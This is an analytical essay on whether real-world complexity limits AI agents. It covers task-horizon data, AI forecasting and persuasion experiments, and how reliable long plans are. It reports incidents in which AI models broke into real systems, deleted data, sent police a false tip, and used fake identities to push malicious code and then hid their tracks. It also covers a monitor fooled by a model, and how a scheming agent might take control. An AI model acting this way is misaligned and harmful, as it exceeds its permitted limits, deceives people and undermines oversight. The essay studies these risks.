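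Verifiability may also not be the right dividing line. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures from inside OpenAI. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on the training of new models and at 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but they failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Agents did worst at these coding tasks even though they are among the more verifiable, since programmers can usually test whether such code works and how fast it runs.

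The best evidence for a growing gap comes from Ramez Naam, whose earlier argument about computational complexity did not hold up well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam's ratios for the most advanced models imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast from METR's trend.

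This is a serious challenge to reading METR's chart as a forecast of what agents can do at work. Together with Udinmwen's figures, it also suggests that real work differs from METR's tasks in more than average difficulty. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, which are 10 to 20 times as long as the 12-minute tasks they complete 80 per cent of the time. On METR's tasks in 2025, the tasks agents completed half the time were only four to six times as long as those they completed 80 per cent of the time. Length seems to be a weaker guide to difficulty in a real office, where an agent can fail at a ten-minute job because nobody told it something that everyone else knew.

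However, Naam's comparison has three weaknesses. The benchmark horizons are extrapolated from a general index of AI performance, so some of the gap may come from converting the index into horizons. OpenAI's staff also choose which tasks to give their agents. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If people hand over messier jobs as agents improve, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the agents' abilities. Finally, four months is a short time to establish a trend.

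### A delay or a barrier

If messiness makes horizons shorter by a fixed factor, it only delays progress. With horizons doubling every seven months, agents would close Naam's 33-fold gap (roughly five doublings) in about three years. With the four-month doubling that Newsroom America reports, they would need about 20 months. Messiness would matter far more if it slowed the growth of horizons. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving o1's horizon would delay the arrival of AI that can do month-long software tasks by about 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

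Researchers would need a fixed set of tasks to tell whether messiness only delays AI agents or is a lasting barrier. The tasks would take people equally long but range from very tidy to very messy. Every new generation of models would attempt the same tasks, and experts would judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them. If horizons on the tidy tasks kept doubling every seven months, they would grow about 35-fold in three years. If agents reached the same success rates on the messy tasks a year or two later, messiness would only be a delay. If success on the messiest tasks barely improved in that time, while experienced people kept succeeding at them, this would be good evidence of a lasting barrier.

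The agents should also get the documents, conversations and practice that an experienced employee has. Otherwise a flat result might only mean that they hadn't been told enough, which is easy to fix. Some of the tasks should involve people who are free to change their behaviour once they see what the agent is doing. Neither METR's 2025 tasks nor the Remote Labor Index includes such people, so their reactions could be a barrier to agents that neither set of scores reflects.

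## Does complexity cap how well AI can predict and persuade people?

If people's reactions are the main obstacle to a scheming agent, it matters whether AI can become much better than people at predicting or changing those reactions. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

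As of the end of 2026, the forecasting prediction still holds, but barely. The persuasion prediction is mostly untested, because the experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders rarely involved persuading people to act against their own interests.

### Error that no forecaster can remove

Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is irreducible error, the noise term in the baker's formula. Some outcomes depend on things nobody can know in advance, such as a candidate's heart attack the week before a vote. This error limits how well anyone can do, and they think people are already close to that limit at many tasks, though not at chess.

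The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, shows how such a limit works. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has probability *p* given everything anyone could know, a forecast of *q* scores on average

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The forecaster can reduce only the first term. If *p* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and someone who says 0.6 averages 0.22, so a perfect forecaster scores only slightly better than a competent one.

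However, the limit depends on what the forecaster can find out. Suppose a private poll would reveal whether the chance is really 0.9 or 0.5, with each equally likely. A forecaster who sees the poll would get an average score of (0.09 + 0.25)/2 = 0.17. The limit of 0.21 applies only to people without the poll, so an AI that reads far more than people do might get below it without reasoning any better. Everyone agrees that there is a limit, but they disagree about how close people are to it.

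### Hurricanes

Weather is chaotic, which limits how well anyone can forecast it, but AI has improved the forecasts. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that its model's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclones were on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain it equates to about a decade of meteorological progress. Ferran Alet, who led the model's development, had earlier told Fortune (2025) that it could give warnings of the same quality about a day and a half sooner than physics-based models. The model also did very well in the US National Hurricane Center's check of its 2025 forecasts, according to The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes*.

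Real forecasters were less accurate than the ideal forecaster in the prediction-horizon formula, so they could still improve before reaching the limit set by chaos. If errors in a storm's predicted track grow by half each day, forecasting a day further ahead with the same accuracy means cutting the error at each lead time by a third.

Still, a decade's worth of progress added only one day, as Barak and Edelman would expect if extra skill helps less and less at long range. The hurricane results also don't contradict the prediction in a Lawfare essay that warnings will remain probabilistic even with artificial general intelligence, though the essay accepts that gaining hours and days is valuable.

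Hurricanes are also much easier to predict than politics, because the physics is the same every season, there are decades of records, and a forecast doesn't change a storm's path.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in spring 2026, people came first and second and an AI from the company Preseen came third. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the summer Cup. With so many entrants and so few questions, winning takes a lot of luck. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen and has reason to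 promote them.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores:

| Season | Professionals' lead (points per question) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

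The points are logarithmic, so a 20-point lead means roughly that the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of 61 per cent when the bots gave it 50 per cent. With a 0.26-point lead, the professionals would have given it 50.1 per cent.

The summer result is a statistical tie, which doesn't show that the teams are equally good. Wilson's p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could really be six points better. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. But de Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information, so some of the professionals' skill may come from AI.

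These scores give some reason to suspect a ceiling, but they are too noisy to distinguish a stall from a continued rise. The bots gained about 19 points in roughly nine months, then hardly moved. At the earlier pace, they would have finished the summer about seven points ahead of people. Stalling just as they caught up would be a strange coincidence if there were no ceiling.

AI forecasters might also stop improving at the human level because they copy people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI anchored to market prices will follow the market even when the market overreacts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. But the objection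 is a good one, because an AI that mostly repeats prices set by people will predict about as well as people do, however much room there is to improve.

Metaculus already has the forecasts needed to check for a ceiling. If two forecasters have equal Brier scores but give different probabilities, the average of their forecasts must score better than either. For forecasts *a* and *b*, the improvement is (*a* − *b*)²/4, which is 0.01 if they are 20 percentage points apart. Averaging also helps with logarithmic scores. If averaging the professionals' and the bots' forecasts reliably improves on both, then neither team has reached the limit. So the tie is good evidence of a ceiling only if they also give nearly the same probabilities.

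De Neufville mentions that bots still have ordinary faults, such as being unable to open some web pages, sometimes misapplying probability, and sometimes missing connections that other forecasters would make. They can also do research in half an hour that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Both observations make it more likely that bots will improve past parity, though there may not be much room left to improve.

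### Debaters and canvassers

The evidence that people were near a limit is much weaker for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The chats typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political.

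| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Even very good human persuaders left a lot of room for improvement. The debaters had helped choose the topics, had done about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

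The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

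*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with more than 42,000 people in which the AI was more persuasive when it made more factual claims, while tailoring the argument to the person did little. So the AI did not need an especially deep understanding of its listeners. Making as many factual claims as possible is close to a heuristic, which supports the reply that models are unnecessary, at least for shifting the opinions of people who have agreed to listen.

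### Was anyone acting against their own interests?

The debating results don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because changing your mind about a policy is not an action. The fourth experiment comes closer because it measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

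Giving away money left these people poorer, so in a narrow sense they acted against their own interests. But they risked at most a pound, on a cause that many of them presumably approved of, which is quite different from being talked into handing their savings to a swindler. The result counts against a general claim that trained people are about as persuasive as anything can be, but not against the prediction Narayanan and Kapoor made.

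The effects also faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This fading would be a problem for an agent that needs loyal supporters for years, but not for one that needs a single bank transfer today.

### When nobody has agreed to listen

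*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment by Kalla, Velez and Nikolovski that was closer to everyday life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

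Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. The researchers again measured opinions and did not ask anyone to act against their own interests.

The covert chatbot had to wait for people to raise the subject, so its effect may have been small because they seldom did, rather than because they resisted its arguments. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That is reasonable for elections. But an agent with an email account can start the conversation itself, as human swindlers do, although its target still has to reply.

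Simon likewise thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI's large advantage in conversation therefore produces only a fairly modest saving. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for signs that AI's persuasive power in experiments has carried over to the real world and finds none.

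Opponents can also rebut what a persuasive AI says. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that chatbots could substantially raise or lower belief in a conspiracy theory, but that later corrections reversed the rise. A persuader should therefore do much better if its targets don't also hear from its critics.

### How much foresight about people an agent needs

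A limit on how well AI can predict people would protect us only from schemes that need better foresight than people have. People have carried out frauds and coups with ordinary foresight. An agent that only matched ten professional forecasters would still have better advice than many governments take, and it could get that advice on thousands of questions at once. But its opponents could use the same kind of AI, so this foresight alone would not give the agent an advantage.

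Many harmful acts require only rough statistical knowledge of people. Someone sending fraudulent emails needs to know that perhaps one recipient in a thousand will pay, but not which one. A conspirator, however, has to predict what particular people will do, including whether a certain colonel will keep a secret. A ceiling on how well AI can predict people would therefore matter most for long-running schemes against people who react.

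### Scores that would settle the dispute

Another AI victory in the Metaculus Cup, which runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026), would prove little. Researchers could compare the teams more reliably by combining several seasons. The standard error is about 3 points for one season but would be about 1.6 for four seasons together, small enough to reveal a lasting five-point lead. If the bots took such a lead on geopolitical questions, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction. If newer models did no better than older ones on the same questions, and their forecasts converged with the professionals', a ceiling on forecasting accuracy would be the natural explanation.

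Some of the questions should also take a year or more to resolve. Good Judgment points out that Metaculus's comparisons use short-term questions, which provide little evidence about foresight over the time a takeover plot would take.

Testing the persuasion prediction requires an experiment in which people stand to lose something. For example, researchers could give each participant £20, then have either an AI or a trained salesperson try to talk them into swapping it for a lottery ticket worth £5 on average. Participants would know the odds, and the researchers would refund any losses afterwards. If the AI persuaded far more people than the salespeople, the prediction would be wrong. If the two did about equally well, even with no limit on how much or how fast the AI could write, Narayanan and Kapoor would have much better evidence than they have now.

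## How much understanding harmful acts have needed

A limit on how well AI can predict people doesn't protect us from harmful acts that work without predicting anyone. The table sorts past cases by the least understanding the agent would have needed to do the same damage or, if the attempt failed, to succeed.

| What the agent has to understand | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Pathogens; the Morris worm of 1988; the flash crash of 2010 |
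| A local technical setting | Break-ins by AI agents during security tests; a false tip to the police |
| Particular people | An AI agent's attempt to get malicious code past a software maintainer |
| Institutions and their likely response | A largely automated espionage campaign, taken as a whole |

An agent may know far more than a harmful act required. A burglar may be an expert on locks, for example, but walking through an open door doesn't require that expertise.

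### Harm with no understanding at all

The virus that causes Covid-19 has a genome of about 30,000 letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to store, and the whole genome would fit into about 7.5 kilobytes, much less than a typical phone photo. The virus doesn't predict anything, yet the World Health Organization estimated that about 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic.

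Human defences eventually limit most pathogens. Smallpox killed something like 300 million people in the twentieth century, but a vaccination campaign ended its natural spread in 1977. Health workers could work out who the virus would reach next and vaccinate them first, and the virus could adapt only by mutating. So a pathogen can do enormous damage without any understanding, but people who understand how it spreads can still stop it.

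The Morris worm was a program that copied itself from computer to computer. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on 2 November 1988, and it is usually estimated to have reached roughly 6,000 of the 60,000 or so machines then on the internet. US government auditors put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. Morris knew those machines well and needed that knowledge to write the worm, but the worm itself followed fixed rules without understanding what it was doing.

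Most of the damage happened because Morris misjudged how quickly copies of his worm would pile up on the same machine, and the machines slowed drastically. A friend sent an anonymous warning for him, but the worm had disrupted the network so badly that the message arrived too late to help. Programmers at several universities worked out fixes within a day or two. If Morris had understood his own program better, it would probably have done much less harm.

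In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, simple trading rules interacted. A fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the American share market, worth about $4.1 billion. It was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, although hardly anyone new was buying. American regulators later found that in one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

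The Dow Jones share index fell by about 9 per cent on the day, mostly within minutes, before an automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange stopped the slide. Most prices had recovered a quarter of an hour later, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices. The pause limited the damage without anyone having to understand what was happening. Prosecutors later charged a British trader with placing deceptive orders that day. He did have a model of how other traders' programs would react, but people still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

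Evolution had adapted the virus to human cells, whereas a random genome of 30,000 letters would almost certainly be harmless. Morris had written the worm for the machines it attacked, and engineers had designed the trading rules for an ordinary day's trading. These cases show that an agent can do harm without understanding anything *while it acts*, as long as something has already adapted it to its environment. An AI agent gets some of this adaptation from its training, and more if it uses a tool that somebody else has made.

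### Knowing the machine but not the situation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. All four happened during security exercises where the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

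Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk, and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

These acts belong with the local technical setting because they required a lot of knowledge about software but almost none about people. Neither model had to predict what the victims would do when they found out. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. This misunderstanding led it to do the damage, so poor understanding doesn't necessarily make an agent harmless. It can stop an agent from getting what it wants and still cause someone else to lose their records.

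Better understanding would probably have helped in some of these cases. When Anthropic replayed parts of Opus 4.7's run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped as soon as it realised the accounts were real. This was partly luck, since it carried on in most of the replays. But these models were trying to complete an exercise, whereas an agent that wanted to hurt the company would have used a better understanding to do more damage.

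The damage stayed fairly small mainly because the models' aims were narrow. Anthropic found no sign that any of them was pursuing a goal beyond solving the exercise, and it does not present the complexity of the world as an important reason the damage was limited.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published a month later, describes four kinds of less serious behaviour on real websites, including some that belonged to American government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of one of its tools. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far did very little damage.

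In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip saying it had seen "someone matching the description" nearby. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page gave no description of the killer. The model also asked the police to contact it but left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

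Sending the tip required only knowledge of how web forms work and what a tip usually sounds like. Haiku evidently had no useful understanding of the police, which limited the damage, because detectives can do little with an anonymous message that describes nobody. The tip also went to spam. Officials did not explain why, so it could have been due to a well-designed filter or good luck.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours in its report were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. This explanation fits the paywalled data better than it fits the tip. The instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid filling in forms, so Haiku had no obvious restriction to work around. It seems to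 have treated the murder inquiry's page like any other page it was practising on.

The delay is more worrying than the tip. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Haiku sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic found it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October, 81 days after it arrived. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Repeated attempts become much less useful to a crude agent once defenders notice the first few, but here nobody noticed for 72 days. At one form an hour, an agent could have sent about 1,700 in that time, though so many would probably have attracted attention sooner.

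### One agent and one maintainer

The clearest attempt to manipulate particular people came in July 2026, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of security challenges with seven models. The institute deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

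In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. It also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

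This case belongs under particular people because the plan depended on one person's decision. The agent had to guess what would make the maintainer trust a stranger, and then what would calm his suspicions. Writing the code was a technical job, but the code was useless to the agent until someone accepted it.

The protection here came mostly from people. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of one of the agent's files opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and shut everything down within about an hour, though the agents had been acting outside their limits since 25 July. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant. Another maintainer might have approved the code. If one in 50 would have, an agent that approached 100 independent projects would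 have an 87 per cent chance of at least one approval.

Mythos 5 misunderstood its situation. In its reasoning, it referred to the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but such a file is just as likely if a human programmer uses one of these assistants. An agent that thinks it is talking to a machine is probably worse at deceiving a person, so the mistake may have helped the defenders.

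But Mythos 5 probably didn't attack simply because it lacked the knowledge. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools and added facts to the notes from which the model resumed its work. These facts suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four facts added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. With all 16 added, it still went on attacking in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went on attacking in 3 of 25 replays.

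The taxi network had a good map but still got lost, and Mythos 5 also seems to have had information that it did not act on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", because the model's bad arguments always favoured carrying on. They admit that their evidence for the cause is indirect. This matters for the argument from complexity because an agent's answers to questions about its situation may be a poor guide to what it will do there.

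### When ordinary obstacles stop an agent

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security challenges to see how often models would attack outsiders, and looked at the reasons the models gave for holding back.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (%) | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | Out of bounds or harmful |
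| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | Out of bounds or harmful |

The practical barriers included ordinary website checks meant to keep automated programs from opening accounts. Elkus expects this kind of friction to defeat machines, and it did stop some attacks. But people built most of it on purpose, and it may become less effective as models improve. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack and mostly cited practical obstacles, while its more capable successors sometimes succeeded.

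The recent Claude models look much better, but some of them often suspected that they were in an alignment test, so they might behave worse elsewhere. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were made up.

### Espionage with people in charge

Spying on governments and companies takes some understanding of institutions, including which organisations hold valuable secrets, what those secrets are worth to whom, and how the victims and their governments are likely to respond. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into the systems of about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

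The campaign as a whole needed understanding at the top of the scale, but Claude's share needed only an understanding of the local technical setting. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. Claude carried out most of the campaign without knowing it was espionage, because the operators had told it that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate company.

The figure of 80 to 90 per cent measures the quantity of work and is a poor guide to its difficulty. If the few decisions that humans made were the ones that needed an understanding of institutions, a misaligned agent acting alone would have to do the hardest part itself. The case is therefore good evidence that AI can do the technical work of a serious crime, but hardly any evidence that it can do the non-technical work.

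Claude's mistakes limited the damage somewhat. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025, and over the next ten days it closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. By then, the intrusions had succeeded against a few of them.

### The incidents nobody noticed

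We know about all these AI cases because somebody noticed them, which probably makes agents look clumsier than they are. Suppose 100 clumsy agents and 100 skilled ones each cause one harmful incident, and people notice 90 of the incidents caused by clumsy agents but only 10 of those caused by skilled ones. Clumsy agents would then account for 90% of recorded incidents but only half of all incidents.

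Anthropic's searches partly protect against this, because the company went through its own records without waiting for victims to complain. The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that included a break-in from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found nothing else as serious.

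This is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own tests, but it doesn't cover the many agents that other people run. The search also relied on an AI reader, which can be misled. A new monitor that Anthropic tried out, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package because the model's claim to be in a simulation persuaded the monitor too.

The records are unrepresentative in the other direction too. Most of the cases come from security tests in which people had told a model to attack something and had removed its usual safeguards, as the programmer Willison (2026) points out about the AISI test. A faulty prompt in some of AISI's runs also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Agents doing office work may behave much better, so we can't infer a rate for ordinary use from 9 runs out of 43.

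No catastrophe caused by an AI agent is on record, and because a catastrophe, unlike a false tip, would be hard to overlook, this is good evidence that none has happened. None of the incidents came close to the threshold in California's law of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. But the lack of catastrophes so far is weak evidence about the future. Agents acted against real outsiders in 17 runs, 10 of them AISI's and seven from Anthropic's four incidents. If each run had carried a 16 per cent chance of catastrophe, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. The real risk in those runs was surely far lower, but we know that from what the agents were doing, not from the count.

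### From small harms to large ones

Past cases clearly show that an agent can cause small harms without much understanding. Agents have deleted records, stolen data and sent the police a false tip, all with a poor understanding of where they were and whom they were affecting. In some cases, that poor understanding caused the harm. A complicated world gives an agent more ways to be wrong about its situation, so complexity may make such accidents more common.

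Large harms caused without understanding have depended on special conditions. The pandemic virus killed millions with no understanding, but a virus makes billions of copies of itself and has a long evolutionary history. An AI agent could similarly cause a large disaster without a good model of the world if it set off something already fitted to spread, or if it acted inside a tightly connected system, as the selling program did. How often an agent would get such an opportunity depends on what people leave within its reach, and none of these incidents measures that.

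A defender of the argument from complexity would expect AI agents to do worse as their tasks require more understanding, and these agents did. They broke into computers, failed to win over a maintainer, and took part in espionage only with people making the main decisions. But there are very few cases, and the model that failed with the maintainer was treating him as a character in an exercise. Its failure is little evidence of how an agent would do if it knew it was dealing with a person and had planned accordingly.

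The incidents also don't show whether power-seeking works as a habit, since these agents were apparently pursuing the tasks people gave them. None had to keep what it gained against a determined effort to take it back, as an agent seeking lasting control would.

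## Can local competence add up to lasting control over people?

If any mistake ruins the plan, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete a 500-step plan only about 0.7 per cent of the time (0.99^500). If the agent catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 1,000 ruins the plan, and it succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. Even without repairs, 500 independent attempts at the whole plan would give the agent about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. People who agree about how good an agent is at single steps can therefore disagree about whether it could take over a country.

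The 96 per cent figure is the least reliable, because defenders learn from failed attempts. If each failure has a 10 per cent chance of leading them to block the plan permanently, the agent's chance of ever succeeding is about 6 per cent, however many attempts it plans.

Attempts can also fail together when nobody is watching. If one plan in 150 is sound and the others contain a flaw that the agent can't see, repeating the same plan 500 times is no better than trying it once. Agents behave a bit like this. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that when models attempted the same METR task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if they had been independent.

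### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The 500-step calculation gives every step the same risk. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a similar model for real tasks, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent that completes a day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time. It would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks about one-seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

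This simple curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, which has an extra adjustable number. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of smaller ones and that agents recover badly from mistakes. People did better than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies about 6 per cent at 12 hours, but they succeeded at more than 20 per cent of those.

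In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success at a task of length *t* is

2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The difference matters a great deal for long plans, as the formula shows for an agent and a person with the same *h*:

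| Length of task | Success at a constant rate (%) | Success with *k* = 0.6, as for agents (%) | Success with *k* = 0.37, as for people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of *h* | 93 | 84 | 74 |
| *h* | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 times *h* | 0.1 | 6 | 20 |
| 100 times *h* | Practically 0 | 0.002 | 2 |

Zhao objects that curves like these can't show that the failure rate falls over time, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half its tasks and 10 hours on the rest. It will succeed at about 47 per cent of one-hour tasks and 44 per cent of two-hour tasks. Its failure rate is constant on every task, but the overall rate appears to drop sharply after the first hour because the agent has already failed at nearly all the hard tasks by then.

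Repeated runs of the same task offer a way round this. If the failure rate is constant within each task, two runs should both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. If the rate rises during a task, both runs should succeed more often than the single longer run. For the five most advanced models in METR's older data, Zhao's results pointed to a rising rate. In the newer data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and no model in either set showed a clearly falling rate. The method also relies on several assumptions that can't be tested with these data, so nobody yet knows whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

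Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by making the same task longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. On every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Among the models that answered without reasoning first, the best was almost perfect at the start, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own.

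Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness, and one of them, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Small improvements in accuracy also let agents finish much longer tasks. If an agent has a constant error rate and never repairs its mistakes, raising its accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets it finish tasks of 693 steps, rather than 69, half the time.

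### A hot mess

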